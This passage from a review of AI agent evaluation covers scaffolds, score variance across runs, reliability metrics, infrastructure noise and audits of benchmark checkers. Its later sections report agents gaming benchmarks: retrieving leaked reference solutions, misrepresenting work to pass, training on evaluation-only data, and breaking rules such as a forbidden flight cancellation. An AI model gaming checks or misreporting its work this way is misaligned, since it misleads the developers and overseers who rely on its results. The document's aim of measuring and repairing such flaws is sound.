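- The auditor inspects the computer without seeing how the executor worked. It isn't allowed to change anything, and the manager can mark a requirement as completed only if the auditor has found evidence for it.

The cycle repeats up to 25 times. This design could reduce the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed, since failed attempts disappear from the history while established facts stay on the list. In one test, an agent in an ordinary scaffold kept returning to an unresponsive dialog for more than 400 steps and scored 0.59. With the new scaffold, the manager recorded which evidence was still missing, later executors collected it another way, and the score rose to 0.92.

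Ma and colleagues compared scores with and without their scaffold on three benchmarks. WeaveBench consists of 114 tasks that mix screen control and commands.

| Benchmark and model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, all 108 tasks, Qwen 3.7-Plus, full score | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, full score | 20.6% | 35.3% |
| WeaveBench, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
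| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |

The OSWorld 2.0 results are weak evidence for the design. The agents in the left-hand column used only the screen, while agents using the new scaffold also had a command line. Some or all of the improvement may come from that extra tool.

The subset is also small, with only 34 tasks. Opus 4.7 completed 7 of them without the scaffold and 12 with it. With the scaffold, it completed eight tasks that it had failed without it, but failed three that it had completed, two of which fell from a perfect score to zero. A split of eight to three could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract gives the results as 20.0% and 34.3%, which would correspond to 7 and 12 tasks out of 35, not 34.

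The WeaveBench comparison is more convincing because both agents ran through Claude Code and could use the screen and the command line. However, the new scaffold used 2.3 times as many tokens, and the original agent might also have improved with more tokens. On Terminal-Bench, the scaffold solved more tasks with 24% fewer tokens, so extra computation can't explain that gain. The success rate there rose from 59% to 89% on system administration, where an auditor can check whether a program is installed or a service is running, but fell from 79% to 67% on data science. Ma and colleagues suggest that data science tasks often depend on hidden standards, which an auditor can misunderstand as easily as the executor.

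A list of established facts is also less reliable when the environment changes. Ma and colleagues found that the auditor may confirm an outdated state if new information doesn't replace an old entry. In the shared folder, the entry "nobody has the old spreadsheets open" becomes false when a colleague opens one, and the auditor will detect this only if the manager requests the same check again.

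## Repeated runs and differences between test machines

Most benchmarks give an agent one attempt at each task and report the share it solved. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much such a score depends on luck. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 GitHub issues of SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 trajectories. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses the next token. At 0, the model should always pick the most probable token, so every run should be the same.

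| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Average score | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% |

In each of the 12 combinations, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Two runs picked at random are usually closer than that. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points, so two runs of the same agent differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. Developers often announce improvements of that size.

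### How identical runs come apart

Scores varied at temperature 0 because the servers that run models don't always round their calculations the same way. The rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, goes through the pages of a long list. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with a plan to search for the relevant class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and solved the task. The different wording explains why the two runs retrieved different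 information, but it didn't make failure inevitable, since the first run had also found the right file.

Repeated runs of the same task usually diverge early. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0. Standalone outputs vary in the same way, but an agent's early choice also determines which command it runs and so what it observes next. If the command changes a file, the two runs continue from different states. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to increase the variation, though they didn't test this.

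Average scores can be stable even when results on individual tasks are not. In 2024, the *SWE-agent* paper reported six runs with GPT-4 on the same 300 problems. The agent solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of them in each run, but 32.7% were solved at least once, so the problems solved differed quite a lot between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one set-up five times with GLM-5.1, a mid-range model. The overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. But of 32 combinations of a task and a type of user, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

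### At least once or every time

Two measures of this variation are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. The pass@k measure comes from tests of standalone code, where one working program is enough. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer needs a correct result and nobody can pick the best of several attempts.

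To estimate them, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs and k is 2. Six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

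A simpler method, used in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), raises the observed success rate to the power k. Here it gives 64% instead of 60%. It overestimates on average because a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. The error can be large when k is close to n. For k = 5, it gives 33%, although the agent did not succeed in all five runs.

Two agents with the same pass@1 can have very different values of pass^k. For example, one agent might have an 80% chance of success on every task, while another always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

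| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | Almost 100% | 17% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks, never the others | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A developer who can test the results and retry would prefer the agent with an 80% chance on every task. An office would probably prefer the other agent for its shared folder, because staff can learn which jobs it can't do and do those themselves.

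Real agents fall between these two cases. The last column below is what pass^5 would be if every task were equally hard for the agent.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass^5 if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |

Both agents' results are far more consistent than the figures in the last column, so some tasks must be reliably easy for each agent and others reliably hard, as METR found with GPT-5. But the number of tasks DeepSWE-preview solves five times in a row is less than half the number it solves in an average attempt.

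### What more runs can and cannot fix

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes to detect a real improvement with 80% probability. At the typical level of variation, each agent needs about 36 runs of the whole benchmark to detect a one-point improvement, 9 for two points and 2 for five points.

These numbers apply to comparisons on the same 500 tasks. Somebody who wants to know how an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind faces a second source of error, which is the choice of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two with this formula for the variance of an average score:

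Var = (τ² + v/N) / M

- M is the number of tasks and N is the number of runs per task.
- v is the average of ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the agent's chance of success on a task. It measures how unpredictable single attempts are.
- τ² is the variance of ρ between tasks. It measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent.

Repeating the same tasks reduces only v/N. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, one run of 500 tasks gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, and ten runs of the same tasks lower it only to about 1.9. With the same computation, one run of 5,000 different tasks would lower it to about 0.7. New tasks are therefore more useful for estimating an average, but estimating pass^k requires repeated runs. When two agents do the same tasks, much of the error from the choice of tasks cancels out, which makes their difference easier to measure than either score.

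The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work people care about. If they aren't, adding more runs or more tasks from the same source won't correct the score.

### Customer service in τ-bench and its successors

In τ-bench, the agent works for an online shop or an airline. It has rules to follow and commands for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions hidden from the agent but wording its messages differently each time. An attempt succeeds if the final database matches the expected one and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires. Repeated attempts therefore test whether an agent can handle different versions of the same conversation, though the simulated customer's mistakes can also affect the results.

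GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the shop's tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. In one failure, a customer wanted to exchange two items from an order. The rules allow only one exchange per order, so the agent has to find out all the items the customer wants to exchange before it makes the exchange. It exchanged one item immediately and then could not exchange the other. This permanent error might not have happened if the questions in the conversation had come in a different sequence.

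*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added 97 tasks set in a bank, with about 700 documents that describe the bank's products and procedures. The agent has to find the rules in these documents, and it can use some commands only after finding them there. In March 2026, the best single-attempt score was 25.5%, for GPT-5.2, and no agent had a pass^4 above 13.4%. Finding the documents was only part of the difficulty, since the best agent solved just 39.7% of the tasks when given the necessary documents at the start.

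Single-attempt scores have since doubled. Barres (2026), in *news*, reported a best score of 37.4% in May, and Artificial Analysis now lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. One task is worth about one point, so the differences between these three scores are too small to rank the models. The scores also don't show whether agents have become more consistent.

Newer benchmarks in the family cover other kinds of work. In *τ-Voice*, agents serve customers by speech. They complete 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear audio, while GPT-5 completes 85% in text. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) has an agent build a customer-service agent from a company's records, then tests the result on simulated customers. The best builder, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the tests, while agents designed by experts passed 82.2%.

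In recent tests of other kinds of work, consistency still varies a lot. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code three times on 107 problems from operations research, a field that covers planning and scheduling. The agent solved 47 problems at least once but only 14 in all three runs, including just one of the 34 hardest. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests analytical work in several stages, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of tasks at least once in three attempts and 31% every time. On a different group, GPT-6 Astra solved each task either in all three attempts or in none.

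### Four kinds of reliability

Reliability means more than succeeding every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and scored each from 0 to 1.

**Consistency** is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. The main measure, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the earlier example, the agent with an 80% chance on every task would score 0.36 and the other agent would score 1. A second measure compares the actions in each pair of runs, and a third measures how much cost and time vary. The overall consistency score is the average of the three.

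**Robustness** is whether an agent still succeeds when conditions change slightly. The measure is min(A′/A, 1), where A is the normal success rate and A′ is the rate under the changed conditions. Rabanser and colleagues calculated it separately for failing commands, changed data formats and reworded instructions, and averaged the results.

**Predictability** is how well an agent's confidence matches whether it succeeded. After each task, the agent outputs its confidence c, from 0 to 1, that it succeeded. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

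The safety score is 1 − P × S, where P is the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule and S is the average severity of those cases. A language model rates the severity of each case as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5, its safety score is 0.95.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that deletes a database 1% of the time but otherwise behaves well would still get a high score.

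One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest dated from early 2024, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench airline tasks five times. The study excluded the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them.

Over these two years, accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Across runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Most handled failing commands well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Newer models broke fewer rules and gave more realistic confidence figures, but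 on GAIA they were no better than older models at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures.

The comparison between accuracy and overall reliability is less informative than it looks because the overall score combines measures that behave very differently. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks lists results for 13 agents, and 12 of them have a robustness score above 0.9. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, so these agents have little room to improve on that third. Predictability partly measures accuracy. If an agent is always fully confident, its predictability score equals its success rate. The most accurate agent on the page, at 83.1%, scored 0.87 for predictability, and the least accurate, at 32.1%, scored 0.41.

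The low outcome consistency is better evidence that capable agents remain unreliable, since neither problem affects it. But 26 airline tasks is a small sample, and five runs per task make the measure imprecise. An agent that succeeds on half of its attempts should score 0 but would average 0.2 with five runs per task. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, and another scaffold might make the same models more or less consistent.

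Varying actions between runs isn't always a fault. An agent that archives old spreadsheets in a different order each month does the job equally well, although the variation makes its work harder to audit.

Later proposals keep the dimensions but use them differently. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports each measure separately and recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin, so that a developer cannot choose convenient ones afterwards. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add two dimensions, recoverability and governability. They also argue that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its tools or the documents it uses change, and that the affected parts then need new tests.

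### Fifty-two runs of one job

A company that wants an agent for one particular job needs to know how much the agent's results on that job vary. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, asked them to improve it, and tested each improved program on a million flights that no agent had seen. They measured AUC, the chance that a program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.715.

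One study ran three scaffolds with two models, 52 times for each of the six pairings. Scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were only 0.0095 apart. With three runs per pairing, the weaker pairing scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Comparing the scaffolds reliably would have required roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A larger model from the same family raised the average by 0.0091, but with one run of each model, the smaller one would still have scored higher 28% of the time.

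Picking the best of three runs, however, was enough to get a better program, with a median score 0.0081 higher than that of a single run. This required first checking that the programs followed the rules. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent's program broke the rules on using data, for example by training on a labelled file meant only for evaluation. These runs included the seven highest scores, so choosing by score alone would have selected a program that broke the rules. Much of the programs' improvement over the original was also specific to the test year, and only a third of it remained on flights from the following year.

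### The computer as part of the test

Scores can also change when the test runs on a different computer, because an agent installs software and runs programs that can use up the machine's memory and disk space. A model writing a standalone answer doesn't use the test machine's memory or disk while it writes.

Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, in part because the two test systems enforced resource limits differently. The benchmark specifies an amount of memory and processor time for each task. Anthropic ran the tasks in containers, isolated environments that each get a share of a machine's memory and processors. Its system reserved exactly the specified amount and stopped any container that exceeded it, even briefly. The leaderboard's system let tasks exceed the limit temporarily. On Anthropic's machines, up to 6% of tasks failed because of container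 errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, describes an experiment with six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits. The model, scaffold and tasks stayed the same.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | – |
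| Three times as specified | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

As resources increased to three times the specified amount, errors fell by 3.7 points, but success rose by much less because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4. The additional successes came from agents using methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

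One task, for example, requires fitting a statistical model. Some models start by installing a standard set of Python packages, which under tight limits uses up the memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions and succeed under both tight and generous limits. Agents that use little memory therefore have an advantage under tight limits, while generous limits favour agents that make good use of large tools. The threefold threshold is approximate, since it comes from six settings on one benchmark, and Anthropic found effects of different sizes with other Claude models.

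The effect is smaller when tasks need less memory. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the normal memory raised the success rate by 1.54 points. Anthropic's staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responded more slowly when many people were using it, but they didn't measure this.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two resource levels for each task: the amount the machine guarantees and a higher limit at which it stops the container. The two should be close enough that any difference between scores at each level is within the noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the specification met this condition and removed about two-thirds of the infrastructure errors, though a higher limit does not fix defects in the tasks themselves. Until developers publish these settings, Anthropic advises scepticism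 about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points.

Another approach is to remove infrastructure failures before calculating a score. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* runs each task five times and excludes a run if, for example, the account ran out of credit, the test environment stopped working or the agent made no tool calls. This works when a server breaks down on its own, but running out of memory is harder to classify because the agent may have chosen a wasteful method, as when an agent filled the disk with audio in an OSWorld 2.0 run. On a real computer, a user would consider that the agent's mistake.

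### Terminal-Bench 4.0

The current version of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, uses Anthropic's method. Its maintainers first ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Most of the remaining errors occur when a model refuses a task or exceeds its maximum output length.

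The maintainers also corrected 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, meaning that every model in the latest generation solved them five times out of five. Removing easy tasks lowers scores even if the models haven't changed, so results from versions 3.0 and 4.0 aren't comparable.

Developers can now tell from the version number what to do with old results. If the first digit changes, the agent's tasks or environment have changed, and developers have to run the agent again. If the second digit changes, only the checker has changed, so they can apply the new checker to saved runs. If only the third digit changes, the old scores still count.

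The eight-hour limit reduces noise, but it also means the benchmark hardly tests speed. An agent that takes seven hours gets the same credit as one that takes ten minutes.

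## Audits of how agent benchmarks score

Marking a multiple-choice answer only requires comparing it with a key. Checking an agent's work is harder. In the archive job, the agent could use tar or zip and save the archive in the same folder or on another disk. A checker that looks for one particular file name would reject some of this good work. It could also accept bad work, such as the run that lost two hundred lines but left an archive with the right file names in it. The task may also be impossible, for example if the test machine's disk has no room for an archive.

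*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) sets two conditions for a trustworthy score. Outcome validity means that an attempt passes if and only if the agent did the task. Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Standalone programs, like agents' attempts, can be correct in many ways, but their tests only have to examine what the program returns, whereas an agent may have changed anything it had access to.

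### Correct work recorded as failure

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* presents a July 2026 audit of 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The researchers drew them at random from public records, spreading the sample across different agents. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet separately labelled every attempt, using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' labels. These were all 74 on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed.

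| Benchmark | Recorded failures examined | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop tasks) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (copied websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
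| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

Overall, 10.7% of the recorded failures were actually correct work, and 4.7% came from broken tasks. In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum, but the checker rejected its answer. In an AssistantBench task, the agent encountered a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

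The true overall rate for such attempts could plausibly be from 10% to 22%, and the samples for single benchmarks are too small to rank them. The result also depends on who judges. Among the 104 attempts that people reviewed, one human group marked 20% of the verdicts as wrong, while Claude Sonnet marked 8%. Disagreement was to be expected because those attempts included every case on which the models had disagreed. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 wrongly rejected attempts instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10. Publishing only text records therefore makes a benchmark's mistakes harder to find.

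If 10.7% of an agent's recorded failures were actually correct, an agent with a recorded score of 60% should have scored about 64%. Broken tasks account for a larger share of failures as agents improve. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, they cause a tenth of the failures of an agent that scores 50% and half of the failures of one that scores 90%.

The audit did not examine recorded successes, so it can't show how often these benchmarks accept bad work. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers inspected every attempt that OSWorld-Verified's checkers had passed and found no false passes. However, two reviewers agreed that the checkers had rejected 34 correct attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the agent put a new column in position D of a spreadsheet, but the checker looked only at column C. OSWorld's checkers therefore seem to err mainly by being too strict about the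 result.

### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Before releasing Terminal-Bench 2.0, its developers had people and language models review the tasks and tested whether agents could cheat. Users still reported more than 50 possible defects within months of the release. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited the benchmark and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, with more than one defect in some.

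- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the checker disagreed. One checker required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention.
- In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a web page.
- In 8 tasks, the test machine had too little time, memory or other resources for a correct solution to work reliably.

One audit uses three agents. The first collects the task's files, records of earlier attempts and users' reports. The second looks for a defect and proposes a repair, and the third runs the reference solution and challenges the diagnosis. People make the final decision, which proved necessary because the agents flagged only 20 of the 28 tasks that people eventually repaired, along with 15 that people left unchanged.

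The Terminal-Bench team (2026) released the repaired tasks as version 2.1 in May. Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both versions. Scores rose by about 4 points on average, and the largest gain was 12 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Five tasks accounted for most of the change. On one of them, the success rate rose from 5% to 80% once the checker stopped rejecting valid solutions. Other repairs made tasks harder to pass. On a typesetting task, the old checker accepted wrong answers because it was missing the text it was supposed to compare them with. Repairing it lowered the success rate from 53% to 37%.

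The ranking hardly changed between the two versions. The rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order, and no combination moved more than three places. The repairs therefore undermined absolute claims, such as "this agent can solve 60% of the tasks", more than claims that one agent is much better than another. But a high correlation is likely when the agents differ widely in ability, even if some with similar scores switch places. On the leaderboard for version 2.1, Terminal-Bench lists GPT-5.5 in Codex at 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at 83.1%, a gap so small that repairing a single checker could reverse their order.

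Time limits can also change a comparison. With GPT-5.4, Codex scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple scaffold. Giving agents up to 32 times as much time closed most of the gap. Codex was evidently faster, which matters to users, but the original scores made it look as if Terminus-2 couldn't solve those tasks.

Changing either the instructions or the checker can fix a mismatch between them. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, had earlier rewritten the instructions of 11 tasks to state what the checkers tested. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the checker to accept any correct solution, because more detailed instructions can give away part of the answer.

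Tasks outside Terminal-Bench also have defects. Buchanan and colleagues applied their procedure to 34 random tasks from a draft collection based on 29 other benchmarks. It flagged 14, and human reviewers confirmed that 12 of those were defective. The reviewers also found defects that the procedure had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

### Passes that agents did not earn

Some airline tasks in τ-bench contain a request that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The database should end up unchanged in these tasks, so the checker gave the same result to an agent that had applied the rules and one that had done nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent using GPT-4o passed 35%.

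Zhu and colleagues compiled such problems into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten left out information that readers need to interpret the scores. In one programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving anything because it had access to the tests. In another, the tests covered too few kinds of input and overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

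Under the checklist, developers should keep agents away from the answers, clean up the environment between attempts and confirm that a reference solution passes. They should also inspect parts of the state that should stay the same. In the archive job, that would mean checking sync.log and the recent spreadsheets as well as the archive.

These findings show how wrong a score can be, but not how often agents exploit the flaws. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such exploitation in 3,810 passing attempts across five benchmarks. Language models examined each attempt and called it a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately used a shortcut or misrepresented its work to pass. The results below are for SWE-Bench Pro V1.0, a programming benchmark.

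| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The most common shortcut was to find a reference solution that the developers had left where the agent could access it. Violations were rarer on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Claude Opus 5.

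The exact rates are uncertain because agents ran with different settings, including network access, and a task counted toward the rate if even one passing attempt contained a violation. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts by hand. They agreed on 31, and the models' verdicts matched all 31. This is encouraging, but it leaves out the eight attempts on which the researchers disagreed.

False passes can distort rankings as well as absolute scores because some models use shortcuts much more than others. In this comparison, Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had passed 12 of those 13 with a violation. Fable 5.1 would look worse on the original scores mainly because it had stopped using shortcuts.

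Luo and colleagues repaired a few of the affected tasks. Blocking the route an agent had used was sometimes not enough, because the same information was still available another way, so they ran new attempts after each repair and examined those too. In the final versions, no agent reached the protected information in any attempt.

### Commands that did not do what they reported

A checker can also be wrong because a command in the environment doesn't work as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests for this with an "executable contract" for each command. The contract is a set of rules based mainly on the description the agent sees. A program then runs the command in a fresh environment and compares the state before and after.

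τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, includes a command that adds mobile data to a phone line. The command's description requires the line to be active, but the code that should have enforced this rule had been disabled. When researchers ran the command on a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes, billed the customer $80 and reported success.

Bellibatlu and colleagues examined 34 commands in four benchmarks and confirmed seven such defects, plus a related flaw in one benchmark's checkers. The most serious case was MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records. When an agent tries to change a record, the environment returns a success message but changes nothing. The checkers accept this message as evidence and examine only whether the request had the right content. MedAgentBench's developers described this simplification in their paper, but the agent gets no warning. The reported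 success rates for changing records, up to 71%, therefore measure how well models write requests. An agent that reread the record to verify its work would find the old data and might conclude that it had failed.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested all 25 commands that change data in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack, and found that at least five did not match their descriptions. According to one description, a cancelled calendar event will no longer appear, but the event still shows up in searches. Their testing program missed most of the faults they planted to check it, so the true number may be higher.

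It is less clear whether these defects have changed published scores. To test the mobile data command, the researchers built 1,120 artificial attempts that suspend a line, add data and reactivate the line. The checker passed all of them before the researchers repaired the command and failed all of them afterward. But none of the five reference solutions they replayed for this defect used the command on an inactive line. The test shows that the checker can reward a forbidden action, but it does not show that agents often benefit from this.

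### Checking each change to the database

Companies that use agents usually have no reference database to compare results with, so many ask a language model to read the conversation and judge it. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested whether these judgments match the results of a benchmark's own checker. Im ran 2,160 τ²-bench conversations with agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and two people labelled 120 of the conversations.

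In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel a flight reservation, and the agent did so even though the airline's rules did not allow it. The database check marked this attempt as a failure, but the model judge passed it because the conversation was polite and ended well.

Im also used a much simpler check at the point when the database changes, which compares whether the task calls for a change with whether one took place. The people who labelled the sample found 11 conversations with a forbidden change and 55 that were correct in every respect.

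| Checker | Agreement with people on whether the task was done correctly | Forbidden changes accepted, out of 11 | Correct conversations rejected, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Commitment check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the company's rules | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the company's rules | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |

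Giving the judges the company's rules hardly affected GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts but made GPT-5.6 Sol reject most of the good work. In the full set of conversations, GPT-4.1-mini repeated its own verdict 98% of the time but agreed with the database check only 56% of the time, so asking it again would not reveal its mistakes.

The commitment check takes few resources to run, but someone has to specify for each kind of request whether a change should happen. The check also doesn't show whether the change was the right one. People found 53 conversations in which the agent made a wrong decision about changing data, and the check missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the task called for a change, but the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

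The study has some weaknesses. It includes only eleven forbidden changes, and Im and a colleague labelled the conversations themselves. They found it hard to agree on whether an agent had followed the rules, and no checker did better on that question than always answering "yes".

Im also had a model review each change before it took effect, but this produced no statistically significant reduction in forbidden changes. In two cases that Im traced, the reviewing model blocked valid requests because it received a shortened record that left out the order's status or the customer's login. A reviewing model, like an agent, can make such mistakes when it has only part of the state.

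An agent can break rules and still produce the correct final database. For example, canceling a booking leaves the same database whether or not the agent first confirmed the customer's identity. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) cites a study of τ-bench in which 27% to 78% of recorded successes contained a procedural violation, such as skipping a required check.

### Rubrics and the errors of each checker

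A rubric divides a task into criteria and assigns points to each. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, found that rubrics written by language models often include requirements that the user never stated. They can also deduct points several times for one mistake. An agent that picks the wrong product may lose points again for the wrong price and the wrong delivery date. When the same model call writes the rubric and scores the attempt, the criteria tend to fit what the agent did.

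The Universal Verifier, a system that scores agents' attempts at tasks, writes the rubric before examining the attempt and chooses the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It gives one score for how well the agent worked and another for whether the user got the desired result. An agent that does everything right but finds the product sold out can score well on the first and fail the second. A separate step checks for side effects, such as an unrequested warranty in the shopping cart.

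Rosset and colleagues report that the Universal Verifier wrongly passed between 1% and 8% of failed attempts. For two common model judges, the rates were at least 22% (WebJudge) and at least 45% (WebVoyager's judge). The Universal Verifier uses a newer model than the standard versions of the other two, so better rubrics may not explain the whole difference.

| Checker | Bad work it tends to accept | Good work it tends to reject |
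|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | Harmful steps that leave the inspected parts correct, and doing nothing when nothing should change | Valid results that its author didn't expect |
| Step check | Changes of the right kind with the wrong content, if it checks only the kind | Other valid routes, and mistakes that the agent later corrected |
| Rubric | Errors that no criterion covers | Work that lacks an invented requirement or loses points repeatedly for one error |
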